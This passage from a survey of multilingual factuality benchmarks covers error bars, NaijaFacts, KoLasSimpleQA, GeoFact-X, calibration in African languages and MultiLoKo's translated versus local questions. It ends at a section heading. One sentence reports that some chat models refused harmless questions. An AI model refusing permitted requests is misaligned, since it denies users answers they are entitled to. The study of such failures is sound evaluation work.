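A benchmark contains only a few of the questions that someone could ask, and another selection would give a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual 95% margin as 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of questions. For a model that gets 30% right on 250 questions, the margin is about ±5.7 points. If the model scores near 30% in two languages, each with its own 250 questions, the margin on the difference is about ±8 points, so scores of 30% and 37% would be consistent with no difference. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. With 1,000 per language, the size of KoSimpleQA, the margin on the difference is about ±4 points.

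Parallel questions also reduce the margin. A question that is hard in one language tends to be hard in the other, so some of the chance variation from question selection cancels out. If scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5 between the two languages, the 8-point margin falls to 5.7.

Translating one question into ten languages doesn't produce ten independent questions. The mathematics test MGSM translates the same 250 problems into every language it covers. When Miller allowed for this, the margin of error on the average score was 1.88 times as wide as the formula for independent questions gives. Comparing many languages also raises the risk of false positives. Fourteen languages make 91 pairs, and even if a model were equally good in all fourteen, four or five pairs would be expected to show a statistically significant difference by chance.

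Correcting for grader error widens the margins again. Suppose each language has 250 questions and people have checked 200 of the grader's marks, on 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The formula that Lee and colleagues use then gives a corrected score of 20% a margin of about 7 points in English and 15 in the other language, where the true score might be anywhere between 5% and 35%. Most of the extra uncertainty about the grader in the other language comes from its marks on right answers, so checking more of those would narrow the margin most.

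### Languages nobody has tested

Adding questions in the languages already tested does not show how often a model errs in the others. Suppose a company tests its model in languages that account for 60% of its users and finds a 10% error rate. Those languages contribute 0.6 × 10% = 6 percentage points to the overall error rate. The untested languages could add anywhere from 0 points, if the model is always right in them, to 40 points, if it is always wrong. Without further assumptions, the overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

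Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains that, in general, the width of the range equals the share of cases nobody has measured. A million more questions in the tested languages would make the 10% more precise but leave the range 40 points wide. Assumptions can narrow the range, but the stronger the assumption, the less credible the conclusion, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

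| Assumption about error in the untested languages | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 46% |
| At least as high as in the tested ones | 10% to 46% |
| Between 10% and 40% | 10% to 22% |
| Within 6 points of a predicted 25% | about 14% to 18% |
| The same as in the tested ones | 10% |

A company that publishes one figure for "multilingual" reliability is in effect using the last row. This would be reasonable if it had chosen the tested languages at random, but languages go untested because they have little text, few annotators or no funding. At least the lack of text probably raises the error rate as well.

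The assumption that models do no better in untested languages than in tested ones has some support. da Silva and Eicher found that comprehension generally fell further behind English in languages with fewer resources. But there were exceptions, such as Swahili, which fell less far behind than Portuguese, so the assumption is safer for the untested languages as a group than for any one of them. A ceiling of 40% is harder to defend without testing some of the languages where the model is likely to do worst.

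Prediction could narrow the range further. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, used features such as a model's size and a language's share of the web to predict scores on school mathematics problems in 15 languages. Their predictions for a language left out of the analysis came within about 6 points of the real score, or 4.2 points once they added results from ten problem templates in that language. The 6 points seem to be an average error, so some errors would be larger and the table's range is too narrow even if its other assumptions hold. Their analysis also explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages, which a buyer of one model needs to know.

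The study used mathematics because the answers are the same in every language. A model's accuracy on questions about Kano or Dhaka depends much more on which texts it was trained on, so the 6-point figure needs to be checked on factual questions before anyone applies it to factuality. The finding about ten templates is more useful because it suggests that even a very small local test improves a prediction.

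Testing more languages is the surest way to narrow the range. Each added language reduces the share of users for whom reliability is unknown, and languages with more users reduce it more, so a company that wanted a more precise overall figure would test Hindi long before Icelandic. Icelandic speakers would then still not know how reliable the model is in their language.

### Three comparisons with different requirements

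Comparing two models in one language has the fewest requirements. Both models answer the same questions, so a bad translation affects both, though not always equally. A flawed grader can still rank them correctly if it makes mistakes at the same rates for both and does better than chance. However, it will understate the difference between them. The weaker grader in the example above would shrink a true 10-point difference to 5.5 points.

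The same grader can be much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for another, as Fiedler found with two small models on biology questions. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the grader's accuracy figures for only one of them, the wrong model came out ahead, with apparent confidence. The choice of questions can also favour one model. SimpleQA kept questions that at least one of four OpenAI models had failed, which probably puts those models and closely related ones at a disadvantage.

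A ranking in one language predicts the ranking in another fairly well, but not perfectly. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average across 91 languages, but another model beat it in 36 of them. Only 8 of those 36 differences were statistically significant, so many of the others may be noise.

Comparing one model in two languages requires much more, and what has to be equal depends on the purpose of the comparison. To isolate the effect of the language, a team needs parallel questions of equal difficulty, a grader checked in both languages, and separate counts of wrong and declined answers. To find out how often a model misleads Hausa speakers, a team instead needs a representative sample of the questions they ask. Those questions will differ from the ones English speakers ask, and the result should include gaps in the model's knowledge of northern Nigeria.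 A model could do equally well in both languages on parallel questions and still mislead Hausa speakers far more often than English speakers.

A model's average score across languages depends mainly on which languages are included. In *From tests to effect sizes* (2025), Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos tested four small models on questions about short passages in several languages. Each model's scores typically varied by 5 to 12 points between languages, but by only about 1 point when they repeated the test in the same language. Artificial Analysis's multilingual index covers 16 languages. If those languages were chosen at random and a model's scores varied by 12 points between them, its average would have a margin of error of about 6 points, however many questions the firm asked.

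An average across languages also depends on how each language is weighted. If a model has an error rate of 10% in one language and 40% in another, its simple average is 25%. If 95% of its users speak the first language and the rest speak the second, the average weighted by users is 11.5%. Both figures are correct, and readers can choose between them only if the developer publishes the score for each language.

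## Experiments that put the same questions in several languages

Asking the same question in several languages keeps the fact and its obscurity fixed, so a difference in scores must come from the language, the translation or the grading. *PolyFact* (2026) uses this to separate trouble with a language from missing knowledge. Its test set has 2,500 facts in each of twelve languages, including Swahili and Bengali.

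Changing the prompting strategy can prevent some errors. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that models averaged 54.8% accuracy over 13 languages when given each question in its own language, and more than 60% with some other prompting strategies.

Researchers can also keep the language fixed and change the topic. An experiment that varies both produces a score for each combination of language and topic, which shows how much each change lowers performance.

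### NaijaFacts

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as a country's total fertility rate. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote the questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. Each question has separate versions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. With 100 questions, five languages and three countries, each model answered 1,500 items.

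Six of the eight models were large ones from American, European and Chinese developers: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5. The other two, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, were small models that their developers had adapted to African languages. Claude Opus 5 marked all the answers right or wrong, including its own. Refusals counted as wrong, so the results give accuracy but no hallucination rate.

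The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the eight models.

| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| Yorùbá | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

Models scored lower when asked in Yorùbá instead of English, by 9 points on questions about Nigeria, 22 on the UK and 24 on the US. Afolabi and colleagues explain that the drop is largest where models know more to begin with. As a share of the English score, though, the drop was nearly the same, at 44% for Nigeria and the UK and 47% for the US. This fits the earlier formula, in which a score is the share of facts a model has learned multiplied by the share it can produce in the language of the question. On average, these models could produce a little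 over half as much in Yorùbá as in English, whichever country the question was about.

Pidgin lost the least, even though its Wikipedia has only about 1,600 articles, the fewest of the five. Much of its vocabulary comes from English, so a model can process it without having been trained on much Pidgin text. Article counts therefore understate how well models perform in Pidgin.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. In this experiment, the language effect was mostly a problem for the weaker models. On Nigerian questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell from 28% in English to 24% in Yorùbá, while Mistral Large 3's fell from 17% to 2%. On British and American questions, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did about as well in the four Nigerian languages as in English, but Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two thirds of their accuracy.

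The country effect appeared in strong models too. None of the eight models got more than 31% of the Nigerian questions right in any language, whereas the three strongest got 66% to 79% of the British and American ones right in English. N-ATLaS, a model adapted to Nigerian languages, still scored only between 6% and 15%, although it is also far smaller than the leading models.

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language. They report that, in English, scores are 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the United States, a gap more than three times the largest effect of language on the Nigerian questions. But language has a larger effect on the questions about the United States, where switching from English to Yorùbá lowers scores by 24 points. The gap between countries is only about 1.25 times that effect.

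They also repeated the Nigerian questions in the local languages but asked for the answers in English. Accuracy hardly changed, and the largest difference was a gain of 1.9 points for Yorùbá, so writing the answer in Yorùbá isn't the obstacle. They infer that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá doesn't know the fact. That inference is too strong, because the same models got 20% right when the whole question was in English and only 11% in Yorùbá. The models may instead misread the Yorùbá question or fail to connect it with facts they learned in English.

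### Is the country gap a gap in knowledge?

The three sets of questions differ in difficulty, even though every country gets the same question. A factual question is harder when fewer texts contain the answer or when the answer is harder to guess, and the sets differ in both respects. Afolabi and colleagues argue that a difference between countries can't come from the question's difficulty because the question is the same, but this is true only of the wording. A model that understands a question about Nigeria's fertility rate will understand the one about Britain's.

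The answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions come from a single report on the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey. The British and American answers come from a wider range of official publications. An AI research assistant found these answers online, and the Nigerian question writers then checked them. Many web pages probably repeat the figures that such a tool can find. Where a question made no sense for another country, the team used a local equivalent, so some questions are similar across countries but not identical.

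Guessing probably helps models more on questions about the rich countries. Eight British and nine American answers come from international monitoring of water and sanitation. Nearly every household in those countries has basic services, so a model could guess a figure close to 100% and be right without having seen the data. The same guess would be badly wrong for Nigeria. Identically worded questions can therefore be easier for one country than another, but these questions can account for at most 9 points of the 30-point gap.

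The paper tests two other explanations, but neither test is strong. Afolabi and colleagues argue that models don't fail merely because the 2024 survey is recent, since they scored about the same on questions from Nigeria's 2006 census (9.2% correct) as on questions from the survey (8.6%). However, only three questions draw on the census. They also argue that a country's prominence online doesn't matter, because the American and British scores are within about a point of each other even though the United States has a much larger presence on the web. But both countries may have so much coverage that more of it makes no difference, and prominence could still matter for a country with far less.

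Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of fact. Eleven of the Nigerian questions are about the statistical system itself, such as what the abbreviation TFR stands for. Models got 59.8% of these right, which accounted for roughly two fifths of all the correct answers about Nigeria. In a larger English-only test covering all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 scored 95.8% on culture and 97.7% on politics but 26.0% on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suggest this is because official figures sit in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mainly from running prose. If so, models should also do poorly on British figures that appear only in such tables, and questions about those figures would be a better control.

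These models are unreliable for Nigerian statistics in all five languages. But the 30-point gap measures how much less they know about one survey's contents than about British and American figures that are easier to find, not how much they know about Nigeria in general. Afolabi and colleagues report the opposite ranking on Afri-MCQA, a benchmark on everyday African culture, where language was the larger problem.

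### Local and general facts in nine languages

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, sorted topics by how local they are instead of by country. Their benchmark, KoLasSimpleQA, covers Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Hungarian, Korean, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. To measure how local a topic is, the team counted the links from its Wikipedia article to articles on the same subject in other languages. Articles with no such links supplied the "language-specific" questions, and those with the most supplied the "general" ones. The benchmark has 1,306 general and 841 specific questions, which GPT-4o wrote and filtered and native speakers checked.

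Each language has its own questions, so a Thai score and a Czech score aren't comparable. Every question also has an English translation, so the design is parallel only between each language and English.

GPT-4o's average F-score was 90 on general questions and 38 on specific ones, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91 and 31. On the specific questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored far higher than GPT-4o in Chinese (52 to 24) but lower in the other eight languages.

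This drop is hard to interpret for the same reason as the country gap in NaijaFacts, because articles that exist in only one language are usually obscure as well as local. One specific question asks which Cantonese opera singer a certain performer trained under, while a general one asks for the capital of Lombardy. Facts found only in English Wikipedia would make a useful comparison, because they are obscure but written in models' strongest language. The benchmark has none because English isn't one of its nine languages.

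KoLasSimpleQA uses SimpleQA's three marks, so it also shows what models did when they didn't know. These are the average results on specific questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 47% | 19% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 68% | 2% | 97% |
| o1-mini | 16% | 42% | 42% | 50% |

DeepSeek-R1 answered almost as many questions correctly as GPT-4o but gave about 21 more wrong answers per 100 questions, because it almost never declined to answer. The prompt asked for a "best guess", so all three models might abstain more in ordinary use. On general questions, GPT-4o's hallucination rate was even higher, about 93%, although only 9 answers in 100 were wrong.

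GPT-4o then translated each question into English before the tested model saw it. This helped most models in most languages on general questions, but on specific questions models generally did better with the original wording. A likely reason is that models learned facts such as the capital of Lombardy mostly from English text, and facts such as the founder of a small Thai party from Thai text. Translation itself could also cause errors, since the English spelling of an obscure village or singer may not appear in the training data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a developer who translates every question into English would improve answers to general questions and probably worsen those about the user's own surroundings.

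### Five countries crossed with five languages

If models hold some facts mainly in the local language, they should answer questions about Japan relatively well in Japanese. GeoFact-X, introduced in *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025), allows a direct check. It has about 600 questions on each of five countries, and every question appears in all five countries' main languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the questions, and native or highly fluent speakers checked the test portion. A program marked an answer right if it appeared in a list of accepted forms.

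The table gives the percentage of right answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Each country's own language is in bold.

| Language of the question | US | India | Japan | Kenya | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | **56.3** | 32.7 | 41.9 | 31.6 | 24.4 |
| Hindi | 19.5 | **23.3** | 16.1 | 14.3 | 20.0 |
| Japanese | 36.8 | 23.0 | **39.3** | 20.2 | 18.9 |
| Swahili | 24.3 | 32.6 | 17.6 | **22.6** | 13.5 |
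| Thai | 31.9 | 23.8 | 18.5 | 20.7 | **25.7** |

The paper reports that the model answered 33.7% of questions correctly when language and country matched, and 24.3% otherwise. English questions about the United States account for much of that difference. For India, Japan and Kenya, the model was more accurate in English than in the local language. It was slightly more accurate in the local language only for Thailand.

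There is still some sign of a local advantage. In Japanese, the model kept 94% of its English score on questions about Japan, but only 64% to 77% on questions about the other countries. In Thai, it kept all of its English score on questions about Thailand and at most 73% on the others. Hindi and Swahili show no such clear pattern. With roughly 90 test questions per country, each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so only the larger differences are informative.

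Yorùbá gave no comparable advantage in NaijaFacts. When questioned in Yorùbá, models lost as large a share of their English score on Nigerian questions as on British ones. Questions about official statistics are unlikely to show such an advantage because Nigeria publishes its survey reports in English, whereas much has been written in Thai about Thai history and food.

### Confidence and abstention in African languages

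Jiang and colleagues also tested calibration. They asked models to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer, then grouped the answers by score and computed the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a group's stated confidence and its share of right answers. The error was 0.13 on general questions and 0.50 on language-specific ones, meaning that stated confidence on local facts was off by about 50 percentage points on average. Translation into English reduced the error to 0.06 on general questions but only to 0.48 on language-specific ones.

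To abstain well, a model must be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The usual measure of this difference in confidence is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

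*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) measured both properties in English and 16 African languages. The main test was AfriMMLU, 500 multiple-choice exam questions professionally translated from English. Confidence was the probability a model gave to its chosen answer letter. Across seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

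The models were also only about half as accurate in the African languages, and confidence may sort answers poorly whenever questions are hard. Grimbly therefore needed to compare questions of equal difficulty. The difficulty score for each question was the share of 5,226 other models that had got the English version wrong on a public leaderboard. Grimbly used it in several ways:

| English questions in the comparison | AUROC, African languages minus English |
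|---|---|
| All | −0.216 |
| Hardest ones only, until English accuracy falls to the African level | +0.015 |
| The same hardest ones, in both languages | −0.046 |
| All, with more weight on hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.001 |
| Ten bands of equal English difficulty, averaged | −0.191 |

The gap disappears when questions are matched on accuracy, but most of it remains when they are matched on difficulty. This is because confidence is also a poor guide to correctness on the hardest English questions, with an AUROC of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth. Matching on accuracy therefore compares ordinary exam questions in Hausa with the hardest ones in English.

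The questions in the last row are comparable in their English versions, but a question that is easy in English isn't necessarily easy in Hausa. In the four easiest bands, accuracy in the African languages was 46 to 56 points below English. Across all questions, accuracy in English correlated only weakly with accuracy in the African languages (0.35). Grimbly therefore doesn't claim to know whether the models' confidence is weaker in these languages or the questions are harder for them there. Dhar and colleagues described this problem, in which lower ability and harder questions produce the same scores.

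Grimbly measured the share of African-language questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, before its error rate rose above its English error rate. The share was 7.6%, with a margin from 5.1% to 10.4%, so the model would have to decline more than nine questions in ten to keep its error rate down to the English level. If its confidence had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, it could have answered 50.8%, so low accuracy and poorly ranked confidence each account for about half of the shortfall from 100%. The share was highest in Swahili, at about 20%. These figures are slightly optimistic because Grimbly chose each confidence cut-off after seeing which answers were right.

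Recalibration, the standard fix for overconfidence, doesn't help here. Grimbly fitted a correction for each language that lowered the calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of answerable questions stayed at 7.5%. Such a correction might lower every 90% confidence score to 40% and every 80% score to 35%, which brings the scores closer to the model's actual accuracy but leaves the answers in the same order. A company could therefore truthfully report excellent calibration in Hausa for a model whose confidence scores still can't be used to decide when it should abstain.

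Chatbot users usually see a model's words rather than its probabilities, and the confidence that the models put into words was less well calibrated in African languages. When they stated it as a percentage, the calibration error was 0.56, compared with 0.43 for the answer-letter probabilities on the same questions. In English, the two errors were equal. Machine-translating the questions into English raised accuracy by 9 points and closed about a quarter of the AUROC gap measured on questions of equal difficulty in English.

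These results come from fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions with English instructions. NaijaFacts suggests that the strongest models lose much less accuracy in Nigerian languages. Their confidence may also be more reliable, but nobody has yet run Grimbly's comparison on them.

### Predicting success from inside the model

Developers can also estimate confidence from a model's internal activity. A success probe is a simple statistical model that uses this activity, recorded after the model processes the question and before it produces the first word, to predict the chance of a right answer. Training a probe requires many questions with marked answers, which under-tested languages lack, so a probe trained in English would be useful if it worked in every language.

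Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, tried this with 3,000 mathematics problems in English and nine machine translations, including Arabic, Swahili and Telugu. Their main example was the small model Qwen3-4B, which solved 72% of the problems in English and 15% in Swahili. These are its averages over the nine other languages:

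| Language of the probe's training data | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.729 | 0.125 |
| All ten languages, same total number of problems | 0.741 | 0.043 |
| The language tested | 0.758 | 0.031 |

The probe trained in English separated likely successes from likely failures almost as well as a probe trained in the language being tested, but its predicted success rates were four times as far off. A prediction of 60% corresponded to different actual success rates in different languages. Spreading the same 2,100 training problems over ten languages removed most of the error with only 210 problems in each, which is encouraging for anyone building tools for a language with little data.

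This appears to contradict Grimbly, who found that confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones but that calibration was easy to repair. The two experiments share only one African language, Swahili, and Paganelli and colleagues averaged it with French, Italian, Chinese and other languages that models handle well. They also trained a separate probe, whereas Grimbly used the confidence that models express in their answers. Models may have a usable internal warning signal that doesn't show in their answers. Results on mathematics questions can't settle this for factual ones, because failing to solve an equation is different from failing to give a date that was missing from the training data.

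### What shared questions leave out

A parallel design depends on the translations being equally good, and most of these experiments give little evidence of that. If faulty translation makes one question in ten unanswerable in Yorùbá, a model that would otherwise get 50% right in both languages gets 45% in Yorùbá, and the five-point gap looks like a language effect. Grimbly found a probable case of faulty translation in a companion reasoning test, where every system scored at chance on the Lingala questions. The Ewe, Lingala and Wolof versions of AfriMMLU were translated from English by way of French, so errors could enter at either step.

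NaijaFacts translated its questions from Nigerian languages into English, so poor translation would mainly lower the English scores and hide part of the language effect. But an AI grader marked the answers in all five languages, and no person checked its marks. The answers were short numbers, which are less likely to be marked wrongly than names or sentences.

Even a perfect translation doesn't make a question relevant to the people who speak the language. KoLasSimpleQA's general questions in Serbian include one about which city is home to the Tampa Bay Buccaneers, an American football team. This is a fair test of whether a model can use a famous fact in Serbian, but very few people in Serbia will ever ask it.

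The same applies to the clearest language effect in NaijaFacts, where accuracy on British and American statistics was 22 to 24 points lower in Yorùbá. Few Yorùbá speakers need the American birth rate, and those who do can often ask in English. Yorùbá questions about Nigeria are closer to what they might want to know, but the language effect there was only 9 points because accuracy was already low before the switch to Yorùbá. A developer who looked only at the size of the language effect would conclude that the Nigerian questions were the smaller problem, even though the models got 89% of them wrong.

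## Translated questions compared with locally written ones

The cheapest way to make a factuality test in another language is to translate an English one. SimpleQA's questions already have verified answers, so a team working in Hausa would need translators but no question writers and no Hausa encyclopedia. Each translated question also matches an English one, which reduces the margin of error when comparing languages. Translation can cover many languages quickly. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) provides about 14,000 exam questions in each of 42 languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Nyanja. Many facts, such as the boiling point of a metal, are the same everywhere, so translated questions about them are fair.

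About a third of the benchmarks Wu and colleagues audited are translations. Better translation could improve their wording, but a question about American accounting rules would still not test knowledge of Nigerian rules.

### What the English questions are about

Global-MMLU is a translation of MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators examine 2,850 of its questions and mark those that require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. By majority vote, 28% did, ranging from 68% in the humanities to about 3% in science and mathematics. Of the questions that depend on a region, 84.9% are about North America or Europe. Of those that depend on a culture, 86.5% are about Western culture, mostly that of the United States.

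Global-MMLU-Lite, the test behind Artificial Analysis's multilingual index, takes half of its questions from the culture-specific group, which makes sense for studying cultural bias. But if those questions resemble the rest of the group, a model's Bengali score in the index depends more on Western knowledge than its score on the full exam would.

Singh and colleagues also report that rankings are less stable on the culture-specific questions. They ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions and then on each group. On average, 5.7 models per language changed rank on the culture-specific questions and 3.4 on the others. But the other questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble the overall one. A random sample as small as the culture-specific group, which has 792 questions, would also have changed some models' ranks. The comparison therefore doesn't show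 that cultural content caused the difference.

### MultiLoKo's two comparisons

A better test needs local and translated questions in the same languages. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), built at Meta, has both for 31 languages. For each language, the team took passages from frequently visited Wikipedia pages and kept those that annotators judged to be mainly of local or national interest. Native speakers wrote 500 short-answer questions per language about these passages. Two other people answered each question, and the team dropped it if either of them disputed the reference answer or found the wording ambiguous. The team had the non-English questions translated into English, and the English questions into the other 30 languages, both by human translators and with Google Translate. The published results use 250 of the 500 questions in each language.

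This design allows two comparisons. In Bengali, for example, the mother tongue effect is a model's score on questions written in Bengali minus its score on the same questions translated into English, so only the language differs. The locality effect is the model's score on the questions written in Bengali minus its score on questions translated into Bengali from English, which compares different facts in the same language. A positive locality effect means that a translated test makes the model look worse in Bengali than a locally written test does.

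The paper's table of metrics defines the locality effect as above, but its text uses the opposite sign, so that a positive effect means the translated test makes the model look better. The table is probably right, because the paper reports that switching to translated questions left the ranking of models unchanged, and with the sign in the text, Llama 3.1 405B would overtake Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These are the results for six of the eleven models, all now superseded. Scores are percentages, and the other columns are in percentage points.

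| Model | Average score | Best minus worst language | Mother tongue effect | Locality effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4 | 34.8 | +6.1 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3 | 39.2 | +6.4 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 48.8 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.9 | 47.6 | +24.2 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.7 | 28.4 | +2.5 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B instruct | 2.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 | +0.4 |

The average locality effects are small because gains in some languages cancel losses in others. GPT-4o's effects ranged from −22 to +14 points across languages. With 250 questions per score and 30 languages, chance alone would produce extremes of about 8 points in either direction. The largest effects are therefore real, but many of the smaller ones may be noise.

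The type of question also changed which languages looked difficult. When Hupkes and Bogoychev averaged the scores of all eleven models, the order of difficulty on local questions correlated at 0.78 with the order on translated ones. The correlation was often lower for single models, such as 0.54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.45 for Qwen2.5 72B. A developer using translated questions to find its own model's weakest languages would often have picked the wrong ones.

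Local questions don't necessarily rank the languages correctly either, because different people wrote them in each language and nothing kept the difficulty equal. Tagalog had the second-highest average score of the 31 languages, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its writers asked easier questions. If so, the translated questions may give a better idea of how well models handle Tagalog than the local ones. The 35-point gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash's best and worst languages also includes differences in question difficulty.

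The best evidence for using translated questions is that the models ranked the same on both sets, so someone who only wanted the best model on average would have chosen the same one with either. But these models were easy to rank because their averages ranged from 2.5% to 34.4%. The averages of today's leading models may be much closer together.

### How exact-match scoring produced the outliers

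MultiLoKo uses exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to a reference answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. When asked in English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned at length instead of giving a short answer, so its responses rarely matched and it scored only 4.8% on the English-written questions. Its 24-point mother tongue effect, the strangest figure in the table, comes from a score of about 28% in the local languages and about 3% on the same questions in English, so it isn't evidence about what the model knew. Hupkes and Bogoychev explain the problem and leave the model out of their analysis of the effect.

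The scoring method probably also explains the low score of Qwen2.5 72B instruct. The model is a chat version of Qwen2.5 72B, and training a model to hold conversations is unlikely to erase seven eighths of its factual knowledge. Chat models in the study often answered in full sentences, for instance that Francisco Franco was born in 1936, when the scoring program accepted only the year. Prompts for base models, which have no conversational training, included five sample answers before each question, while prompts for chat models included none. The paper doesn't break down Qwen's errors, so this explanation isn't certain. Some chat models also refused harmless questions or gave different answers from their base versions.

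A model's score can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Kunz (2025), in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge*, introduced SwedishFacts, a set of about 1,290 questions that two student assistants wrote by hand. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored zero in Swedish by exact match but 25% by recall, a looser measure that looks for the words of the reference answer anywhere in the reply.

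Recall has the opposite fault. When asked for the occupation of the football coach Sven-Göran Eriksson, one model answered correctly but then listed several teams he never managed, and the answer still counted as right.

Scoring by exact match probably doesn't explain most of the differences between languages for the best models on MultiLoKo. Hupkes and Bogoychev also tried looser measures, including one that accepts any reply containing the reference answer, and report no new patterns. But they noticed late, from suspiciously low Urdu scores, that their program wasn't removing Urdu punctuation, which had lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini. They acknowledge that they are less likely to spot errors in questions and answers in languages they don't understand, which would make the results for those languages less reliable.

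### Does asking in the local language help?

For most of MultiLoKo's languages, models did better on local questions in the local language than on the same questions translated into English, even though they are generally stronger in English. Flaws in the translations may explain part of this gap, since they would lower only the English scores.

Other benchmarks don't consistently show the effect. In Kunz's tests, most models did slightly better when asked about Sweden in English, though Gemma 3 27B's two scores were nearly equal. A version of Llama that AI Sweden had adapted to Swedish scored 10 points higher in Swedish, but it also answered the English questions in Swedish, and the scoring program marked many correct answers wrong, much as MultiLoKo's program had done with Claude.

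Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, suggest that two effects work against each other. A model may understand English better but find local facts more easily in the local language. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages on two kinds of multiple-choice questions, some about the local culture and some that need no cultural knowledge. Using a statistical model of ability and question difficulty like the one described earlier, they computed

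local-language advantage = (local − English ability on cultural questions) − (local − English ability on other questions).

The second bracket measures how much worse a model is in the local language generally. It averaged −0.79, which would lower a 50% chance of a right answer in English to about 31%. The first bracket was positive for some languages and negative for others. After the subtraction, the local language had an advantage in 98% of the model-language combinations examined.

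This result is weaker because the two sets of questions were translated in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions from the local language into English, while the other questions came from Global-MMLU and had been translated from English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the English scores on cultural questions and the local-language scores on the rest, and both errors increase the apparent advantage. However, native speakers checked the English versions, and the leading commercial models in the study, including GPT-5.4, mostly did better on cultural questions in the local language even before the subtraction, so the effect may be real for strong models.

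### Machine and human translations

Machine translation lowered the average score of every model in MultiLoKo compared with human translation. The paper gives the drops as 2% to 34% of the human-translated score, though the averages in its table imply drops of roughly 10% to 25%. Hupkes and Bogoychev think the main cause is poor translation, which can make a question unanswerable. The rankings of models on the two versions correlated at 0.97, and only models with nearly equal scores changed places. Scores in individual languages changed more, by up to 12 points averaged over the models. In Russian, Swedish and Urdu, models did better on the machine translations.

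*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found that translation errors mainly change scores rather than rankings. It cites an earlier study of a Spanish version of MMLU, in which mistranslations reduced GPT-4's accuracy by 6% to 13%. Such errors can matter less where translation tools are good. In *Recovered in Translation* (2026), a better method of translating MMLU raised models' scores by only 0.9% on average in seven languages, including Ukrainian and Turkish.

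MultiLoKo used Google Translate, but many teams now translate with language models, and those translations may be too easy. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) found that, across a range of existing tests, models' accuracy was 4.1 points lower than in English on human translations but only 0.6 points lower on translations by a language model. In one of these tests, PAWS-X, models judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Their accuracy fell by 2.0 to 8.7 points in the four languages with human translations, but by at most 1.5 points in the nine languages with translations by a language model, including Swahili and Thai.

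The paper suggests that translations by language models stay closer to the English wording, which makes them easier for other models to understand. The two kinds of translation mostly covered different tasks and languages, so part of the difference may have other causes. The paper also reports a comparison using identical questions and concludes that translation accounts for some of the difference.

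The choice of translator can therefore exaggerate or hide the gap between English and another language. If the same pattern holds for BHRAM-IL, whose factual questions Gemini 2.5 Pro translated, a small gap between English and Odia would be weak evidence that a model is nearly as reliable for people who write their own questions in Odia.

### Can a translated exam stand in for a local one?

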